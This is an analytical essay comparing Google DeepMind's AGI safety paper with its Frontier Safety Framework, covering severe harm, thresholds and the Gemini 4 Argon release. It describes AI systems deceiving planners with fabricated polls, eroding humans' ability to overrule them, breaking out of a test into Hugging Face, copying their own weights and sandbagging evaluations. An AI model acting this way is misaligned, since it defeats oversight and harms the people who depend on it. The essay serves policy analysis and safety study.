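Google DeepMind could carry out some of Kulveit and colleagues' proposals with its own models, however. It could test how well the models can influence people's emotions, write persuasive prose or create new ideologies, and monitor more closely how models in use affect their users. Governments would have to carry out other proposals, such as measuring AI's share of the economy, taxing its revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary, because the more profit a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

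Shah told Wiblin that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, governance is less likely to keep up than technical safety work, because governance needs different skills and its practitioners may not want to hand work to AI. He also said that if he had to change careers, speeding up governance is one of two things he would work on. If his forecast is right, the problems the plan leaves to governance are more worrying, because work on them is the most likely to fall behind.

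### Harm without an incident

The definition of severe harm refers to "incidents", so it fits slow harms poorly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent behind it and no single defining event. Some versions do end in a crisis. For example, a government might hand so much work to AI that its officials could no longer run the country, and then the AI systems might fail. That failure would be an incident, but a plan that started with it would not cover the preceding years, when officials were losing the ability to govern.

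Structural risks build up slowly, but the extra time helps only if people notice the problem and can still act on it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could shrink too subtly for people to notice before they had given up their authority. Kulveit and colleagues add that the process could weaken elections, protests and other means of correcting it. An "observe and mitigate" approach fails if people lose the ability to mitigate, so a slow harm may need precautions as much as a sudden one does.

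A single person who always defers to an AI that gives excellent advice can also gradually lose the ability to decide anything alone, even without misuse, misalignment or AI mistakes. Mowshowitz compares this to the Whispering Earring, a story about a piece of jewellery that gives such advice. He thought the label "structural risk" fit when this happened to a whole society, but missed the case of a single user.

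*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) explains why a test before release could miss this. A developer might confirm that no single answer from a chatbot can do much harm, but the harm depends on how readily the user follows the answer. If a user acts on one suggestion in ten at first and on nearly all of them a year later, the unchanged model has far more power over that person's life than it had when the developer tested it.

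### How the plan splits loss of control

The first International AI Safety Report divides loss of control into three kinds. Shah and colleagues place each kind in a different risk area, and their plan covers only two of those areas, so it leaves out the third kind.

| Kind of loss of control | What happens | Risk area | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional active | Someone deliberately causes an AI system to escape or undermine human control | Misuse | Yes |
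| Unintentional active | An AI system undermines human control although nobody meant it to | Misalignment | Yes |
| Passive | People gradually hand over control or stop exercising it | Structural risk | No |

The split exists because each kind needs different safeguards. Stopping a person who wants to release a dangerous AI system has more in common with stopping a terrorist who wants a weapon than with correcting a system's faulty goals. This is a practical way to organise research, but it means the plan may cover or exclude the same outcome depending on how it comes about.

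In one of the paper's examples of misalignment, an AI system that helps plan a city decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout. It knows most people would object but believes they would agree if they knew better, so it fabricates polls, hides complaints and persuades the planners to adopt its design. The approach covers this case because one system deliberately deceives people. If a hundred cities each adopted a similar design because their honest AI advisers recommended it and nobody felt able to disagree, the residents might have just as little say, but the cause would be structural.

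*The Veto Variable* (2026) blurs the line further by arguing that a single AI system could bring about the end state Kulveit and colleagues describe, even without competition and while trying to keep people well off. People's power to overrule the system is an obstacle to it, whatever its goal. If its goal protects only people's welfare, the system has little reason to preserve that power, because people can be comfortable without it. It might therefore look after everyone while steadily removing their ability to overrule it. Under the 2025 scheme, this would probably count as misalignment, since changing one system's goals could prevent it. But observers who saw only a prosperous society in which people no longer decided anything might not be able to tell which kind of loss of control had occurred.

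### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Of the plan's risk areas, misalignment fits the break-in best, because OpenAI had not intended it. It was not misuse in the plan's sense, because no user had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

The break-in would count as a mistake only if the agents lacked the information to recognise that they had left the test. An agent that honestly believed Hugging Face's computers were part of the exercise would have made a mistake, like the system that told a joke at a funeral. But the plan defines "knowingly" broadly. If training had taught the agents to pursue a good result regardless of limits, the break-in was misalignment, because the cause lay in the systems themselves, even if no agent ever stated that aim. Although many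 agents were involved, the break-in was not a structural risk either, because better safety controls at one company could have prevented it.

The break-in was not severe harm, because it did not significantly harm humanity, but it showed how severe harm could happen. Agents that can escape a test and break into another company's computers might one day reach a power grid or copy their own weights to a place where nobody can delete them. The plan's second line of defence, restricting and monitoring the model, is meant for this kind of behaviour. A developer that investigated only incidents that caused severe harm would have ignored some of the best evidence yet about whether that defence works.

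## Do the two definitions decide anything in Google's safety rules?

Google takes on no new duties when a system becomes an Exceptional AGI. Google DeepMind follows the Frontier Safety Framework to decide whether a new model needs special safeguards, and the framework does not use the Levels of AGI scheme. Severe harm affects the company's safety rules only indirectly. The framework uses the idea to identify which capabilities the company tests for, but does not define the term.

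### How the framework works

The latest version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that Google DeepMind lists is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Its main tool is the critical capability level, which it defines as a level at which a model "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" if the company adds no safeguards. To set one, researchers identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, and then the smallest set of capabilities it would need to do so.

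Version 3.1 added a second kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, for dangers that are significant but not severe.

| Area | Kind of level | What the model can do | Does the wording refer to severe harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Tracked | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks | Yes, to exclude it |
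| CBRN weapons | Critical | Help the same people enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Yes |
| Cyber | Critical | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at that scale | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Critical | Substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at that scale | Yes |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | No |
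| AI research: acceleration | Critical | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates (it must already have done so) | No |
| AI research: automation | Critical | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | No |

Before the first general release of a new frontier model, Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close the model is to each critical level. The testers try to give the model the tools and computing power that a real user might add. Each critical level has an alert threshold slightly below it, and a model that crosses the threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the threshold, experts study how close it is to the critical level, and the company draws up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but if the experts think the critical level is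 still distant, the company may move the alert threshold instead.

If a model is below every level, the company considers its risk acceptable under the framework. If the model has reached a critical level, the company must develop safeguards, test them, and write a safety case before an internal governance body can approve a general release. A tracked level requires a risk assessment but no safety case. For the AI research and stealth levels, the company must also approve risky uses inside Google, such as having the model build security infrastructure.

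None of these steps involves comparing a model with skilled adults across a wide range of tasks. Google DeepMind decides which models to test by comparing them with Google's other models, and it counts a model as "frontier" if its general capabilities are close to or above theirs.

The automation level is the closest thing in the framework to Exceptional AGI, because Google's AI researchers are presumably among the best in their field. But a system that could replace all of them would not be an Exceptional AGI if it were very bad at law or medicine. Morris and colleagues' levels also don't account for cost, so an Exceptional AGI could miss the automation level because it cost far more to run than a team of researchers.

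### "Severe harm" in four versions

Google DeepMind used the term "severe harm" in its rules nearly a year before Shah and colleagues defined it. In May 2024, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described a critical capability level as the minimal level of capability a model must have "to play a role in causing such harm".

In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) defined the levels by a "heightened risk of severe harm", and later versions of the framework have kept the phrase. The new wording could exclude some cases. If a terrorist uses a model to translate a chemistry manual, the model has played a role in the attack, but it has hardly raised the risk if a dictionary would have worked as well. Version 3.1 makes this comparison explicit for the misuse levels by counting harm as "additional" only relative to a world without generative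 AI.

Version 3.0, from September 2025, was the first published after the paper. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had sharpened the definitions of its critical levels, but it kept the general definition and did not adopt the paper's account of severe harm. It did not adopt that account in April 2026 either, when it added a glossary explaining terms such as "safety case" and "alert threshold". Version 3.1 cites the paper only in two footnotes, which point to the paper's chapters on safeguards against misuse and misalignment.

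The framework gives no figure for "significant" or "severe" harm, and this gap matters more now that Google has introduced tracked levels. Suppose a model could help someone carry out a chemical attack that would kill 60 people. If 60 deaths count as significant but not severe, the model may have reached only the tracked level, and Google can release it after a risk assessment. If they count as severe, Google also needs a safety case.

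The paper and the framework use the same vocabulary differently. Shah and colleagues define severe harms as those that would "significantly harm humanity", while in the framework "significant" harm is less than severe.

### Why cyber risks can arrive early

Shah and colleagues acknowledge, in relation to Exceptional AGI, that no single level marks the point where severe risks begin. The framework's separate levels for each danger follow from this. For example, an AI system could carry out a cyberattack without skill in law, medicine or most of the other subjects a general system would have to master, and even without being better than the best human attackers.

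Suppose a leading security specialist examines 100 programs a year and finds a serious flaw in two of them. A model that finds a flaw in only one program out of 1,000 is twenty times worse at the task, but if it examines 100,000 programs a year, it will find 100 flaws. These numbers are invented, and attackers would still have to turn the flaws into working attacks, but a system far below the 99th percentile on each attempt could become dangerous because it is fast and cheap to run.

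Shah and colleagues expect AI to be especially capable at cyberattacks because it already operates on computers, defence is difficult, and much information about attack methods is public. They worry that AI will help attackers find unknown flaws faster and will eventually carry out whole attacks by itself, which would let any motivated group work on a much larger scale.

Google DeepMind's tests reflect this concern with cost. Its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro examined how far the model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks if someone built it into a larger AI system. The model's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, crossed the alert threshold for cyber in February 2026 but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document. Google therefore had a warning about one dangerous capability without having to decide whether the model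 was any kind of AGI.

Cyber thresholds pose their own difficulty because software and attackers' skills keep changing. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, calls it "inherently difficult" to set a clear threshold for extreme risk. Researchers discover new flaws while software makers repair old ones. An attack that was devastating when a company wrote its threshold might fail a year later, and a once rare skill might have become common.

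### Turning "severe" into a test

Shah and colleagues want developers to translate each capability threshold into a measurable score on a set of tasks. A vague idea of severe harm makes this difficult. For example, before anyone can test whether a model "meaningfully" raises an amateur's ability to cause severe harm, somebody has to decide who counts as an amateur, how large an increase is meaningful, and which harms are severe.

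Testers could ask 200 people without special training to plan a harmless task that resembles a biological attack, and give half of them access to the model. Suppose 5 of the 100 people without the model succeed, and 15 of the 100 with it. The success rate is three times as high with the model, an increase of 10 percentage points. Allowing only for chance, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 18 points.

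The experiment measures only the increase in the success rate, so even a perfectly accurate result would not show whether the model had passed the threshold. If 20 amateurs a year attempted a real attack, the extra ten percentage points would mean two more successes. If each one killed 30 people, the model would add 60 deaths a year, and if each killed 10,000, it would add 20,000. Analysts have to estimate the number of attempts and the damage from other evidence, and no experiment can determine how many deaths count as severe.

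The framework's wording for its misuse levels, "additional expected harm at severe scale", is also ambiguous. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the additional expected harm is 0.002 × 100,000, or an average of 200 deaths a year. The model may fall below the level if "severe scale" describes that average, but it is clearly above the level if the phrase describes the attack itself. The second reading better fits the purpose of preventing catastrophes, but it needs some minimum probability, because otherwise even a one-in-a-billion chance of such an attack would count.

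Google DeepMind partly deals with this by testing models against "reference scenarios", specific attacks that its researchers have worked out in advance. Each scenario specifies the attacker's skills, the weapon and the likely damage, which gives testers something definite to measure. The researchers still have to judge severity when they choose the scenarios. The company acknowledges in the framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

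The levels for AI research don't use the word "severe", but they contain other vague terms. For example, nobody can say exactly when progress has accelerated "substantially". Google DeepMind can at least use its own records to judge this, since it knows how fast its researchers work and does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into speeding up AI research than it does.

### Safeguards and other companies' models

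When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind still has to decide how strong the safeguards must be. It weighs how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other companies already offer. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release would add little risk.

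This reasoning can be sound for a single release, because an attacker who can already get the same help elsewhere gains little from another model. But if five companies each use the others' weak safeguards to justify their own, all five models can stay poorly protected. Google DeepMind recognises that many of its measures will protect society only if the whole industry adopts them, but the rule on comparable models gives each company a reason to wait for the others.

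The rule can also require different safeguards for two models with the same capacity for severe harm. The first model to reach a dangerous capability needs strong safeguards because nothing like it is available. A later one might need weaker safeguards even though it could help with the same attack.

### The case of Gemini 4 Argon

Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026 shows how the rules work in practice. On 30 September, Google presented Argon as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google would withhold its most powerful model from the public for now. Caixin's *谷歌发布Gemini 4模型 强调安全防"越狱"* (2026), whose headline emphasised protection against jailbreaks, reported that only "trusted" cyber defenders could use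 the model and that Google planned to open access fully once it had improved the safeguards.

The restriction lasted less than two weeks. On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers would get access. The same day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's approach to the model's safety and security. Dragan and Popa had both worked on the 2025 paper.

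Google applied the framework's thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses Argon against the critical levels for CBRN weapons, cyber and harmful manipulation, and against the tracked level for CBRN weapons. A separate chapter on loss of control covers both critical and tracked levels. The report also covers independent external tests for each kind of misuse.

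Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, and found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. Both findings suggest that Argon is below the critical levels, which require a substantial acceleration or the complete automation of a team's work. A system that was poor at most other professions could reach either level, so Argon could be checked against them without being placed on the six-level scale.

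The section on CBRN weapons also considers whether Argon recognised that it was being tested and deliberately did badly. A model that can hide its capabilities could undermine any rule based on capability thresholds, because testers may place it below a level it has reached, and Google would then release it without the safeguards for that level.

The September restriction fits the framework fairly well. Limiting access to a small group carries less risk than a public release and gives Google time to strengthen a model against jailbreaks. Under the framework, Google can also skip the full capability assessment for a small, low-risk release if the governance body approves. But the restriction alone does not show that Argon had reached the critical level for cyber, because Google can also apply safeguards to models below that level.

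Google's idea of severe harm shaped the framework's thresholds before Argon was tested, but the percentile that defines Exceptional AGI played no part in them. The framework would have required the same tests and safeguards whether Google rated Argon Expert or Exceptional. If Google had changed its idea of severe harm from tens of thousands of deaths to fifty, its researchers would have had to consider many smaller attacks, and the critical levels for misuse might have been lower.

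### Should the paper and the rules match?

There is a good case for keeping the paper's scope separate from the release rules. Research on overseeing very capable systems can take years, so researchers need to imagine a system that doesn't exist yet. People deciding whether to release a finished model need specific tests they can run within weeks. If Google had made Exceptional AGI the trigger for safeguards, it could have released a model with dangerous cyber skills without them because the model was mediocre at most other work.

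Shah and colleagues also keep the two roles separate, since they offer Exceptional AGI only as an illustration. On this view, the framework is not flawed for leaving the level out. Similarly, an engineer can study how bridges behave in extreme storms without including those storms in the rules for opening each bridge to traffic.

The case is weaker for severe harm, because both documents depend on that term. Shah and colleagues leave its threshold to society, but in practice the company's researchers choose the scenarios, and its governance bodies decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Governments and other outsiders may advise "where appropriate", but they have no vote under the framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the tracked levels and stronger security but calls the new governance section thin. It also criticises the framework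 for relying on internal judgement "with limited external accountability".

Google has not promised to take special precautions when a model reaches the 99th percentile, or to ask the public what counts as severe harm before releasing it. Readers could easily mistake the paper's definitions for such promises, especially if they read only the summary. The paper outlines "our approach to building AGI that avoids severe harm", and it often describes safeguards in the present tense, as things the company puts in place.

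The paper attaches no action to the Exceptional AGI level, so critics could not use it to show that Google had failed to act on such a system. A real commitment lets outsiders see when a company has broken it. In April 2025, the month the paper came out, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had apparently violated its promises to governments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's testing and limits. Critics could check whether that document existed. At an international summit in Seoul, Google had pledged to be publicly transparent about how it carried out its safety evaluations, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets.

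### What the paper commits Google to

The paper is a research agenda that gives Google's work a direction, but it commits the company to very little that anyone could enforce. Shah and colleagues set no date, budget or condition for a release, and they do not promise to stop development if a problem in the agenda remains unsolved.

The framework goes further by having Google DeepMind assess a new frontier model before general release, require a safety case if the model reaches a critical level, and review the rules at least once a year. The company can still rewrite the framework, and it only "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities if a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety".

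California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their published frameworks for catastrophic risk, and Google cannot remove that requirement by itself. The law does not require developers to follow their research papers.
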